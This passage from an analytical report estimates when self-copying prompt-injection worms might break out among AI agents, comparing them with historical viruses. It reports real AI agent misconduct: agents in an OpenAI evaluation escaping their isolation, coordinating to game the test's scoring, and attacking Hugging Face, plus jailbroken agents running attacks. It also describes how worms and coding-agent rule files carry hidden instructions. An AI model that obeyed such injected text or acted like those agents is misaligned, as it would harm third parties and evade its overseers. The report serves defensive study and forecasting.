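The table uses each measured success rate as the chance that a reader will obey and copy a worm, although the rates for the GPT-5.6 models did not measure that. The real chance could be lower, because a self-copying injection has to achieve more than an ordinary one and few attackers have anything as strong as GPT-Red. It could also be higher, because a worm's author needs only one text that works, and an average over many attacks can hide one that works very well. Suppose that one attack in 25 always succeeds and the others never do. The average success rate is 4 per cent, but an attacker who finds the successful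 one will have a worm that every reader obeys.

Not all agents run the newest model, either. OpenClaw's users choose their own, and a cheaper or older one may be much easier to fool. *Mind Viruses* also found that susceptibility varied between models, with only three of the six it compared accepting AI supremacy.

### How close each demonstration came to a working outbreak

Cohen's 1983 virus worked among real users, but the later outbreaks happened on other kinds of machine, and the people who wrote those viruses had to write their own programs. McNamara's DMV was much closer to a usable virus. It ran in ordinary copies of Word, and anyone with the code could have turned it into a wild virus by removing the boxes that announced each step. Cabir was a finished worm, and the person who released it needed only a copy and a suitable phone.

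Morris II resembles Cohen's virus in how much work it left for an attacker. It showed that a method worked on assistants the researchers had set up themselves, so an attacker would still have had to find a real product with the same weakness and adapt the worm's text to it. AgentWorm is closer to Cabir. It worked on software that people had already installed, with its usual settings, and Zhang and colleagues published a minimal implementation so that others could check their results. An attacker would still have had to adapt that implementation, but the remaining work was probably small.

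Håkon Måløy's attack on Copilot for Word is the nearest parallel to DMV, partly because both used Word documents. In *AI Worming through Word*, Willison (2026) quotes a description of how an infected document can pass the instructions to further documents even when the attacker's original is no longer present. The attack worked on Microsoft's own product rather than a test system. Willison linked to Måløy's write-up on 29 July. If Måløy published it a day or so earlier, after his 144-day wait, he had a working attack by early March 2026, about the same time as AgentWorm.

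A prompt worm would have far fewer suitable hosts in OpenClaw's 40,000 copies than Cabir had in the 20 million Symbian phones of 2004. But Cabir could spread only between phones within a few metres of each other, a limit that doesn't apply to agents in a shared channel. The Witty worm caused an outbreak among fewer than 40,000 machines because a network already connected them.

A finished prompt worm may also go out of date faster than earlier programs did. A Symbian phone bought in 2004 stayed vulnerable to Cabir until its owner replaced it. An AI company can retrain a model or change its instructions, and a text that worked in March may then fail in July on every agent that uses the new version. Somebody who waits two years to release a published prompt worm would probably have to rewrite it. This protection depends on companies making the change, and Microsoft had not managed to do so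 for Måløy's attack by the time he published.

### Which demonstration should start the clock?

| Demonstration | Date | Hosts | Copying shown | Age in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greshake and colleagues | February 2023 | Mock email assistant | One step | 3 years 7 months |
| *Agent Smith* | February 2024 | Simulated chat agents | Many generations | 2 years 8 months |
| Morris II | 5 March 2024 | Test email assistants | One hop, according to Zhang and colleagues | 2 years 7 months |
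| *Prompt Infection* | October 2024 | Teams of test agents | From agent to agent within a team | 2 years |
| AgentWorm | March 2026 | Unmodified OpenClaw | Up to five hops | 7 months |
| Måløy's attack | About March 2026 | Copilot for Word | From document to document | 7 months |

The best single date for the first proof of concept is 5 March 2024. By then researchers had demonstrated both successive generations of copying and a realistic kind of host, though not in the same experiment. *Agent Smith* showed many generations of copying in February 2024, in agents that could do little except chat. Morris II then used email assistants, and commercial models as well as an open one. A case can also be made for February 2023, because the text in Greshake's experiment ran and copied itself. But a worm's copies must be able to make further copies, and one forwarded email does not show that. Using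 *Agent Smith* as the starting point would lengthen any lag by about three weeks, and using the 2023 experiment would lengthen it by about a year.

March 2026 is the better starting point for the narrower question of how long a worm takes to spread once someone has shown that it works on widely used software. The lag from Morris II is comparable to the one from Cohen's virus to Brain, because in both cases someone still had to adapt the method to widely used machines or programs. The lag from AgentWorm or Måløy's attack is more comparable to the months-long lags for DMV and Cabir. Comparing Cabir's three and a half months with the two years and seven months since Morris II would wrongly suggest that a wild prompt worm was long overdue.

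The lag for model-driven worms should be measured separately, starting from the experiments that Air, Volkov and colleagues published in May 2026 and Guan, Blanchard and colleagues published in June. An outbreak of these worms requires a freely available model that is good enough at breaking into computers and small enough to run on the machines the worm captures. An outbreak of prompt worms depends instead on how many agents can write to one another and how often they follow instructions in what they read. These conditions can change at different speeds, so an outbreak of one kind would tell us little about how long the other will take.

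## Field observations: has a prompt worm spread outside the laboratory?

By mid-November 2026 nobody seemed to have published a confirmed case of a prompt worm spreading among agents whose owners had not agreed to a test. But several incidents came fairly close, and the press called some of them worms.

### Three tests

A hostile text counts as a prompt worm in the wild only if an agent acted on it and passed on a copy, and a second agent outside any experiment received that copy and did the same.

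One infected machine was enough to count for earlier viruses, because a disk virus on a stranger's machine had usually copied itself at least once to get there. Prompt worms need a second agent to count, since a hostile post on a public website may be there only because its author typed it. A copy can also be inert, as the ones in OpenAI's simulations may have been.

A text that passed all three tests would give a date for the first wild sighting. An outbreak would need a much longer chain.

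| Candidate | What observers recorded | An agent acted on the text | It passed on a copy | A second agent outside any experiment did the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook, January to March 2026 | About 2,000 posts with worm-like features | Possibly, in a few cases | Possibly, in a few cases | Not shown |
| SANDWORM_MODE, February 2026 | A software worm that gave coding assistants hidden instructions | Not shown | No, the software copied itself | Not shown |
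| Miasma, June 2026 | A software worm that planted a rule file for a coding agent | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| "Skynet", summer 2026 | An attacker's instructions, sent to a decoy | Not at the decoy | Not at the decoy | Not shown |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Agents giving one another tasks | Yes | Partly, as delegated work | No, all were in OpenAI's evaluation |

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site, similar to Reddit, whose members are AI agents. It opened on 27 January 2026 (*The Moltbook Illusion*, 2026). *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site claimed more than 1.5 million registered agents within weeks, most of them running OpenClaw or similar software. Moltbook was an obvious place for a prompt worm to appear because these agents read strangers' posts and could publish their own.

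Papadopoulos and colleagues searched posts made up to 18 March 2026 and found about 2,000 with worm-like markers, from about 400 authors. One was a self-copying post associated with a board called m/askmoltys. But they found few organic reposts, and the average of five posts per author suggests that accounts kept publishing their own material. If the texts had been contagious, we would expect many authors with only one or two posts each, although a few very busy accounts could have raised the average.

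Even a repost that looks organic is hard to interpret, because agents on Moltbook can publish similar text without copying one another. *Form Without Function* (2026) explains that every agent fetched a file of instructions from the site every 30 minutes and carried it out as a checklist. When the site redesigned this file around 1 March, the number of posts fell by 48 per cent. The comparison covers only a week before the change and four days after it, so other events may have contributed. Still, if thousands of agents suddenly behave alike, the cause may be a file they all downloaded. Anyone who took control of that file could have given orders to every agent within half an hour, but this would not have been a worm, because the orders would have come from the site rather than spreading from agent to agent.

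People are another possible source of the posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that the agents follow their owners' instructions and that ordinary scripts may have produced some of the posts. It also argues that malicious instructions could spread through the site to large numbers of agents. To show that this had happened, researchers would need to know what each agent had read before it posted, but the public record contains only what it wrote.

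Moltbook may also have been less favourable to worms than it looked. In laboratory tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents told they were on a social network trusted messages less and caught mind viruses much less often. The site's busiest period may have been short, too. *The Moltbook Illusion* says activity had largely wound down by 6 February, though this is hard to reconcile with *Form Without Function*, which measured a 160 per cent rise in posts after changes to the site on 25 February.

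The case for an actual worm on Moltbook is weak, because nobody seems to have traced a copy of a copy. If some of the few organic reposts came from agents that had obeyed the text, a lenient reader could still date the first sighting in the wild to early 2026, about two years after Morris II.

### Software worms that carry prompt injections

Two worms that attacked programmers in 2026 combined ordinary malware with prompt injection. AI Era's *SANDWORM_MODE npm worm* describes 19 malicious packages, first observed on 20 February in npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The packages contained a self-copying program that waited two to four days and then connected new tools to the victim's AI coding assistant. Hidden instructions in those tools told the assistant to read passwords and keys so that they could be stolen, while the program itself did the copying.

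Miasma is a harder case. According to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026), on 3 June it published 57 malicious packages on npm and also pushed itself directly into source code on GitHub, where programmers share their projects. Forkast reports that the attacker planted files aimed at four coding tools in one Microsoft Azure project. The file for Cursor, an AI code editor, was a prompt injection that applied to every session. The file for Claude Code was a hook, a command that the software runs automatically when a session starts. All four files led to the same credential-stealing program.

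Miasma would arguably have passed all three tests if Cursor's agent obeyed the planted rule and ran the program, the program used the stolen credentials to plant the same files in another project, and a second agent then did the same. The program would have made the copy, but only because an agent followed the text. No such chain through the Cursor file seems to have come to light, and it would be difficult to distinguish from the worm's spread by other routes.

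Miasma could still have spread through the npm packages and the hooks if every model had ignored the text. Its success is therefore little evidence of how readily agents obey, but it does show that criminals were already writing instructions for agents into worms that had reached real victims. Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) treats such worms as a new class that spreads through an organisation's projects via its developers' own tools.

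Ordinary prompt injections are also common in the wild. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security company Ox Security studied 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Prompt injection or tool poisoning, a related trick, appeared in 26 per cent of the agent add-ons that the company had flagged as suspicious. Although this figure covers only flagged add-ons, it suggests that prompt worms are unlikely to be missing simply because attackers have never heard of prompt injection.

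### The "Skynet" instructions

Symantec researchers set up an online decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. In the summer of 2026, an attacker's software tried to use it as a free model and sent it a complete set of instructions. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the instructions covered about 74 tools for tasks such as finding targets, stealing credentials and installing software that mines cryptocurrency. A mode labelled "Skynet" allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

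TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* describes the software as recruiting other agents, which sounds like a prompt worm. But Symantec describes the borrowed model as a "reasoning engine" that plans the attack, while the attacker's own modules carry it out against separate victims. The security company Sysdig recorded a similar operation in which the attacker's tool sent its full instructions to the model with every request, so a decoy can collect them without being infected.

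Symantec's decoy did not run the attacker's tools, so the capture shows only what the attacker wanted a model to do. Some exposed models may well have followed the instructions, but Symantec did not say how many systems the attacker had compromised. The decoy received 127,000 requests, but that figure does not indicate how many systems were compromised, because the requests came from an unknown number of attackers and much of the traffic was reconnaissance.

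The operation could still grow like an epidemic. Symantec noted that the agent looked for more leaked keys and open services, so each compromise could supply the resources for the next. It would then closely resemble a model-driven worm. To be a prompt worm, the hijacked model would also have to pass the instructions on to other agents, which the capture does not show.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

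On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, and some had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that one agent set up a message board in a software store all the agents shared. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

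Text from other agents affected what these agents did. One agent, PHASEONE[big], sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts on to others. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments that originated with PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 per cent. METR also warned that it had relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the transcripts.

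This is the best evidence so far that instructions can travel down a chain of agents that nobody had arranged. But the agents were dividing up a project, not reproducing a text that told them to copy it. They also had a reason to cooperate before they read any messages. Many were stuck on impossible tasks and had already begun looking for ways to cheat, which is how they found the board. Some of the growth came from OpenAI launching more sets of agents on 10 and 11 July.

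All the agents METR counted belonged to OpenAI's evaluation, so the case does not show spread to a second agent outside any experiment. The attack reached another company's systems, but METR does not describe any agent there taking up the assignments. In that respect the incident resembles the runaway Xerox worm, although that worm did not attack anyone else.

### What Chris Inglis meant by "breakout events"

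In October 2026 Chris Inglis, a former US National Cyber Director, wrote in a digital message that the plausibility of AI worms had been "settled by several breakout events over the past six months". The article that quotes him does not name any of the events, though his remark could be taken to mean that worms had already escaped. Formosa Deportiva carries the article in full, and The Free Press Journal's *What Are Self-Replicating AI Worms?* credits it to The Guardian.

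The article was about a model-driven worm that Anthropic's researchers had built. It spread between smart televisions and divided its model among 15 of them to get enough computing power. The article also mentions the Toronto experiment by Guan and colleagues, which would fall within Inglis's six months. Inglis may have meant these demonstrations, or agents breaking out of tests. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), an AFP report from the same week, connects the debate to the escape from OpenAI's test in July. Both the demonstrations and the escapes would support his claim that AI worms are plausible, but neither would involve a prompt worm in the wild.

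Others close to the subject did not think even a model-driven worm had arrived. The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026) quotes Anthropic itself as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied Internet worms since the early 2000s, told Engadget for *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that self-replicating models "are in the future". Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne dismissed the television worm as "stunt hacking".

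### Would anyone have noticed?

Brain probably circulated for about a year before its first large cluster of infections was discovered, and the press did not mention Elk Cloner for three years. A prompt worm could be harder to notice than either. OpenClaw agents wake up at intervals to check email, news and social sites, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that by default the owner sees nothing unless the agent decides to report something. What the agent reads in the background can still enter its memory. Their tests used false information instead of worms and ran on a replica of Moltbook. Agents saved the false information to long-term memory up to 91 per cent of the time. An owner who later noticed odd behaviour might have no record of its cause.

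Investigators have found several AI-run attacks only because the attackers were careless. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an agent that had been attacking a telecommunications company for more than two weeks when researchers came across its working files in an unprotected directory. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes another agent that exposed its own home directory. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google learned from an exposed server of a third system, which wrote and launched attacks without human help. There are probably other such operations that investigators haven't found because their owners secured their files.

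A decoy server can detect attackers who search for targets. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, used one to look for AI agents among ordinary hackers. They combined hidden prompts with measurements of response time, and in about three months they recorded 8 possible agents among 8,130,731 attack attempts. But a prompt worm that spreads through email or posts would be unlikely to reach such a server. To catch one, researchers would need decoy agents with their own inboxes and accounts.

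AI providers can monitor prompts much more easily than anyone could monitor floppy disks, because every request to a hosted model passes through their systems. Unusual volume can attract attention quickly. Google reported a case in which a network of hijacked machines used leaked credentials to make millions of requests to a model, and the credentials were revoked after about 24 hours. A worm that copied itself word for word would also leave the same passage in the traffic of many unrelated customers, which a provider could search for. Rewording would make the worm harder to find, but it also tends to weaken it. The mind viruses that Papadopoulos and colleagues bred for long chains often came to include instructions to copy the text exactly.

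A lack of reports from the public is therefore less informative than OpenAI's statement, reported by Cross, that it saw no effects of its self-copying injections outside simulated tools. But providers cannot see models that people run on their own hardware, and each sees only its own part of a chain that crosses several companies' models. They may also record a worm's actions without recognising that a worm caused them. Anthropic sorted 13,873 observations of malicious activity into the standard catalogue of attack techniques, but found that the catalogue had no entries for attacks that an AI directs by itself.

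The agents in the Hugging Face incident used their message board for about five days inside OpenAI's own evaluation, so a company with access to the traffic may still not stop the activity early. Outsiders also depend on companies to disclose such incidents. OpenAI invited METR's investigators and could redact non-public information from their report, though the investigators did not think OpenAI had removed anything important without saying so. METR later called for independent investigators to have deep access in such cases, according to The Decoder.

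The lack of reports is therefore better evidence against a large outbreak than against a small one. Suppose that, before looking for reports, someone put the chance that a large outbreak had happened at 20 per cent, and thought it would have become public four times out of five. Finding no reports should lower that estimate to about 5 per cent. If the same person put the chance of a chain of only a few agents at 20 per cent, and thought it would have become public one time in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 18 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why one can be fairly confident that no large, conspicuous outbreak had occurred by November 2026, and much less confident that no prompt worm had ever passed between two strangers' agents.

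## Estimating the lag for prompt worms from the historical record

By mid-November 2026 nobody had confirmed a prompt worm in the wild, so prompt worms are a censored case. Their lag, counted from Morris II in March 2024 to December 2026, is at least 33 months. An estimate of the remaining wait depends on which earlier cases are comparable and whether the causes of their delays still apply.

### The full table

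Lags marked "so far" run to December 2026.

| Case | Proof of concept | First wild sighting | Outbreak | Lag | Likely main cause of delay | Drew on the demonstration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elk Cloner (Apple II) | None earlier; Cohen's came in November 1983 | February 1982 | None established | Minus 21 months to sighting | No delay | No |
| Dellinger's virus (Apple II) | About December 1981 | Early 1982 | None established | Weeks to months to sighting; 45 years so far to outbreak | Few machines | Yes, same program |
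| Internet worm | Xerox worms, May 1980 | Morris worm, November 1988 | Same night | 8½ years | Small networks, no willing author | Unknown |
| PC disk virus | Cohen, November 1983 | Brain, January 1986 | 1987 | 26 months to sighting, 3 to 4 years to outbreak | Few PCs, few willing authors | Unknown |
| Unix program virus | Duff, May 1987 | Bliss, early 1997 | None known | Nearly 10 years to sighting, 39 years so far to outbreak | Users exchanged source code | Unknown |
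| Word macro virus | DMV, December 1994 | Concept, August 1995 | By March 1996 | 8 months to sighting, 8 to 15 to outbreak | Few authors who knew the method | Unknown, probably not |
| Excel macro virus | DMV for Excel, by February 1996 | Laroux, July 1996 | Undated | 5 to 19 months to sighting | People shared fewer spreadsheets | Unknown |
| Ransomware virus | Young and Yung, May 1996 | 2006, as a trojan (Gpcode) | WannaCry, May 2017 | 21 years to outbreak | No practical way to collect payment | Unknown |
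| Email worm that needs no attachment | BubbleBoy, November 1999 | Kak, December 1999 | Probably by February 2000 | 7 weeks to sighting, about 3 months to outbreak | Hardly any delay | Unknown |
| Stream virus | 2000 | None known | None known | 26 years so far | No advantage in spreading | – |
| .NET virus | Donut, early 2002 | None known | None known | Nearly 25 years so far | Few hosts at first | – |
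| 64-bit Windows virus | Rugrat, May 2004 | None known | None known | 22 years so far | Few hosts, later no need | – |
| Phone worm | Cabir, June 2004 | October 2004 | Probably by February 2005 | 3½ months to sighting, about 8 to outbreak | Somebody had to obtain and release it | Yes, same program |
| Multimedia-message worm | None earlier | CommWarrior, January 2005 | No mass epidemic | No positive lag | – | – |
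| RFID virus | March 2006 | None known | None known | 20 years so far | Few databases with the flaw | – |
| iPhone worm | None earlier | Ikee, November 2009 | Size unknown | No positive lag | – | – |
| Prompt worm | Morris II, March 2024 | None confirmed | None known | 33 months so far | Undecided | – |

Only Dellinger's virus and Cabir are certain to link a demonstration to a program in the wild, and in both cases the demonstration itself spread in the wild. Elk Cloner, CommWarrior and Ikee had no earlier demonstration, so they can't help us estimate the remaining wait for prompt worms.

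### A survival curve by hand

A survival curve shows the share of cases still waiting for an event as time passes. A reader can draw one by hand by listing the lags from shortest to longest and, at each outbreak, lowering the curve by that outbreak's share of the cases still waiting.

Six cases have both an earlier demonstration and an outbreak with at least a rough date. Where the table gives a range, the curve uses the midpoint, which is 12 months for Concept and 44 for Brain. The curve leaves out Excel because nobody dated Laroux's outbreak and the method was the same as Word's. Another six cases have a demonstration but no established outbreak: Dellinger's virus, Duff's virus, Stream, Donut, Rugrat and the RFID virus.

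| Months since demonstration | Outbreak | Still waiting, six outbreaks only | Still waiting, six failures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Kak | 83% | 92% |
| 8 | Cabir | 67% | 83% |
| 12 | Concept | 50% | 75% |
| 44 | Brain | 33% | 67% |
| 102 | Morris worm | 17% | 58% |
| 252 | WannaCry | 0% | 49% |

The last figure needs a small adjustment because, by December 2026, the RFID virus will have gone only 249 months without an outbreak. It therefore drops out of the count just before month 252, leaving six cases, and WannaCry's outbreak lowers the curve by a sixth, from 58 to 49 per cent.

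Half of the six successful cases had caused an outbreak by month 33, which prompt worms will reach in December 2026. Including the failures lowers the share to a quarter.

The curve is a poor guide to the following 12 months because only Brain's outbreak could fall between months 33 and 45, and its start date is uncertain. If it began before mid-August 1987, the estimated chance of an outbreak in that period is one in three, or one in nine with the failures added. If it began later in 1987, the estimated chance is zero with or without the failures.

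Averaging over a longer period avoids this problem. Between months 12 and 102, the three successful cases that had not yet led to outbreaks had a combined wait of 212 months and produced two outbreaks, or about an 11 per cent chance per year. Including the six failures raises the total wait to 752 months and lowers the annual chance to about 3 per cent. With only two outbreaks, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 1 to 34 per cent without the failures and 0.4 to 11 per cent with them.

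Even 3 per cent may be too high for the average demonstration, because failures leave few traces. If historians have overlooked six failures, the figure drops to about 2 per cent.

### A rule that uses only elapsed time

Suppose an outbreak is sure to come and nothing else is known about its date. Then today is equally likely to fall at any point in the wait. If t months have passed since the proof of concept, an outbreak within the next s months would mean that at least t/(t + s) of the wait is already over. The chance of that is 1 − t/(t + s), or s/(t + s). The astrophysicist Richard Gott popularised this kind of reasoning in the 1990s.

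For Morris II, t is 33 and the chance for the next 12 months is 12/45, or 27 per cent. The answer changes a good deal with the starting point:

| Clock starts at | Months waited by December 2026 | Chance in the next 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Greshake and colleagues, February 2023 | 46 | 21% |
| Morris II, March 2024 | 33 | 27% |
| AgentWorm, March 2026 | 9 | 57% |

The rule gives a 50 per cent chance that the outbreak will come before the wait has doubled, however long it has already lasted. The historical cases offer a rough test of this.

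| Period after the demonstration | Outbreaks among successful cases still waiting | With failures added |
|---|---|---|
| Months 6 to 12 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 11 |
| Months 33 to 66 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 9 |
| Months 60 to 120 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 8 |

The rule works reasonably well for demonstrations that led to an outbreak, but badly for demonstrations in general. Most of the error comes from assuming that an outbreak will always follow. Nine of the 12 cases had not had an outbreak by month 33, and three of those nine later did. If prompt worms have the same one-in-three chance of ever causing an outbreak, the 27 per cent falls to 9 per cent.

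Neither method is very reliable. The curve rests on 12 cases that happened to leave records, and it treats a laboratory network in 1980 and a phone in 2004 as comparable. Some of its dates are matters of judgement, particularly the date of Cabir's outbreak. The elapsed-time rule uses no information about prompt worms except their age. Neither method accounts for the growing number of AI agents, which could matter more than anything in the table.

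### The case that an outbreak is due

In March 2024 James McQuiggan of the security company KnowBe4 put this argument bluntly, telling IT Brew in *Worm fans* that if researchers have a proof of concept, "that means the cybercriminals are already doing it". Mike Wilkes of the security company Aikido presumed something similar about model-driven worms in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*.

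A more careful estimate uses the three shortest lags. Kak, Cabir and Concept caused outbreaks within about 15 months of a demonstration, and each demonstration worked on products people already used. The longer lags had causes that no longer apply, such as small networks and the lack of a way to collect money. Email now reaches almost everyone, and criminals already use prompt injection. AgentWorm and Måløy's attack on Copilot showed in March 2026 that prompt worms could work on real products, so a similar lag would mean an outbreak by about June 2027.

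No case has been confirmed in 33 months, which counts against McQuiggan's version. The careful version is harder to dismiss, but its examples were chosen by their outcome. Duff's virus, Stream, Donut and Rugrat also ran on real systems, and none is known to have caused an outbreak. A working program on a real product seems to make a short lag possible without making an outbreak likely.

### The case that hosts matter and years do not

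On this view, we can infer very little from the quiet since 2024, because a prompt worm had hardly anywhere to spread. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024), the Morris II paper, says that the number of connected AI applications was "minimal" at the beginning of 2024 and would grow significantly within a few years. (This is Stav Cohen, not the Fred Cohen of the 1983 experiments.) It contrasts the worm with Young and Yung's ransomware, which had to wait for Bitcoin and for widespread Internet use.

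In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, published in August 2026, the security writer Daniel Miessler imagines an attacker who has spent months or years collecting email addresses, web forms and other places where an AI might read a stranger's text. The attacker waits to release a worm until enough people have connected agents to their messages. A single worm could then steal data from each victim and send itself to the victim's contacts.

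The historical cases support this view better than they support any fixed lag. A shortage of hosts helps explain the delays before Brain and the Morris worm, and why phone worms did not cause a mass epidemic. Under the elapsed-time rule, another year without an outbreak lowers the chance of one in the following 12 months from 27 to 21 per cent. If the chance depends on the number of hosts instead, it rises during that year as people connect more agents.

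But Lotus 1-2-3 and 64-bit Windows had plenty of hosts and no outbreak, so plentiful hosts are necessary but not sufficient. The argument is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can explain any year without an outbreak by saying there were still too few agents. To test it, somebody would have to state in advance how many agents an outbreak needs, then count the agents that read strangers' messages and can send their own without approval, and no such count seems to exist.

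### The case that most demonstrations lead nowhere

Half of the demonstrations in the survival curve never led to a known outbreak. Attackers also tend to choose the easiest method that makes money, as criminals targeting phones did when they preferred trojan horses to worms.

Prompt injection may follow the same course. An attacker can steal passwords with an injection that never copies itself, and a worm would draw attention to the theft. Miessler himself notes that a large, conspicuous attack would lead everyone to change their passwords, while someone who used stolen passwords quietly could go unnoticed for much longer. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) surveyed 36 attacks that used malicious prompts, and only three involved worms. Trevor Horwitz of the security company TrustNet, discussing model-driven worms, told TechTarget that attackers were more likely in the near term to use AI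 to improve parts of an attack, such as phishing or choosing a flaw to exploit.

The 36 attacks include researchers' demonstrations, though, so the count of three partly reflects what researchers chose to build. One of the three, AgentHopper, spread between AI coding assistants through shared code repositories, so it was closer to working products than Morris II was.

The failed demonstrations are also a somewhat unfair comparison, because several of them only added ways to infect program files. A prompt worm makes ordinary messages infectious, much as macro viruses made documents infectious.

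A worm also doesn't need a profitable crime behind it, as the pranks of Skrenta and Ikee's author showed. Criminals have better options, which is a good reason to expect few criminal prompt worms but is little help in predicting what a bored student might do.

### How prompt worms differ from the earlier cases

**Providers can fix a model centrally.** A company can change a hosted model for all its customers at once, and this could stop a worm without reaching every agent. If each infection would otherwise cause R new ones, a complete fix needs to protect a share 1 − 1/R of agents to stop the spread. That share is 17 per cent at an R of 1.2 and 67 per cent at an R of 3. A single large provider might cover that many agents alone.

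In a later version of their paper, Stav Cohen and colleagues tested a filter that looks for suspicious similarity between a model's input and output. It caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of harmless cases. At that rate, a hypothetical email provider handling a million AI-written replies a day would get about 15,000 false alarms daily.

Microsoft's experience in 2026 suggests that central repair can be fast, but that a company may block one text and leave the underlying weakness in place. Måløy reported his Copilot worm on 6 March. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, his original wording had stopped working by early April, but a reworded version got through. On 14 July Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, and Måløy had got past that fix by the next day. Microsoft did repair another flaw he found,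 which let a web page plant false memories in Copilot. It fixed this for every customer, and none of them had to do anything, but a fix for Outlook required organisations to switch on a setting.

**Models follow instructions unreliably.** Brain's code ran the same way on every suitable PC, whereas a model may follow the instructions in a text once and ignore them the next time. This matters less if the worm gets many attempts. In one configuration of Morris II, about one in five emails generated by an infected assistant compromised a new assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the test used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron.

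If an infected assistant sends 50 emails before somebody cleans it, one recipient in ten has an assistant with the same weakness, and the attack works on one in five of those assistants, the reproduction number is 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1. Each infected assistant then infects one other on average. Doubling the share of recipients with a vulnerable assistant doubles the reproduction number, even if the attack's success rate stays the same. The real number could be far lower, because newer models follow a worm's instructions less often and many assistants ask a person to approve each message. The example mainly shows that a worm whose instructions often fail needs more vulnerable hosts to spread, but can still cause an outbreak.

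**Writing a prompt takes no programming skill.** Stav Cohen and colleagues thought the only difficult part of their worm was the passage that makes the model ignore its usual limits, and noted that people share such passages on blogs and forums. So more people could write a prompt worm than could write a virus in assembly language. Since a shortage of willing authors probably delayed both Brain and Concept, this should shorten the lag.

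The effect may be modest. By 1984 Fred Cohen's collaborators could write a virus in hours, but years passed before an outbreak. Published passages also stop working as companies retrain their models, so a lasting worm might require repeated testing against current products. Måløy could do that testing, but he is an experienced researcher and has withheld his exact wording.

The strongest reason to think that the historical rates are too low is that the number of agents is growing. Attackers have already begun to exploit this growth. According to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, the first of two waves of software worms that used coding assistants' configuration files compromised more than 170 software packages, and Miasma was the second.

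An agent that reads only its owner's files, or that can't send anything without approval, adds little to a worm's reach, so an increase in the number of agents does not automatically mean more hosts.

These differences probably make a first outbreak more likely than the survival curve's 3 per cent a year, and a long-lasting one less likely. More people can start a worm and it can spread to more places, but companies can respond faster than PC owners could. About 10 per cent seems a reasonable guess for the chance of a first outbreak in the 12 months from December 2026, though the historical record alone can't rule out either 3 per cent or 27 per cent.

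### How the forecasts have done so far

Stav Cohen and colleagues made the most useful early forecast, because it was about prompt worms and gave a rough date. In March 2024, they expected worms to appear in real products within a few years, "maybe even in the next two-three years", and to cause significant harm. They reasoned that the infrastructure and knowledge needed for such worms already existed, that companies were quickly adding AI to their products, and that attacks only improve.

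| Forecast | Subject | Date given | Position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stav Cohen and colleagues, March 2024 | Prompt worms in real products, with serious effects | "Maybe" March 2026 to March 2027 | Early end missed, late end still open |
| Miessler, August 2026 | Conditions for a prompt worm in email | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Too early to judge |
| Amodei, September 2026 | AI able to hijack the Internet with a lasting botnet | Within a year or sooner | Open |
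| Anthropic, October 2026 | Small models able to replicate on their own | End of 2026 | Open |
| Chris Canal, October 2026 | When he would be "really worried" about such models | Summer 2027 | Open |

The 2024 forecast looks partly right. AI did spread into many more products, and Måløy got a prompt worm to work in one of them. If a researcher's demonstration counts, prompt worms did "appear" within the forecast period. The serious effects have not followed. The forecast may have helped prevent them by serving as a "wake-up call", as Stav Cohen and colleagues hoped.

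Miessler's forecast is harder to score because he gives dates for the conditions for an attack, such as widespread AI reading of email and much stronger open models, but says only that the attack will come "soon". A 2027 without an attack would count against him, but he hasn't said how long a delay would show he was wrong.

The September and October forecasts concern model-driven worms. According to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in September that AI could take over "the entire internet" with a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) within a year. The Russian news report *Anthropic предупреждает* gives his range as 6 to 12 months.

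On 12 October, Anthropic published its own, narrower forecast that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could become capable of replicating without human help by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* explains that the projection extends a trend in general AI ability rather than in replication itself.

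In Anthropic's network test, a model with 744 billion parameters set up a much smaller model on all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. No other open model completed the sequence without the large model's help. The devices had been left open to intruders, and the large model ran on a separate server, so the test did not demonstrate a small model copying itself from one protected device to another. Tom's Hardware also reports Anthropic's estimate that a small model running on cheap television boxes would need at least 28 hours to set itself up on a new device.

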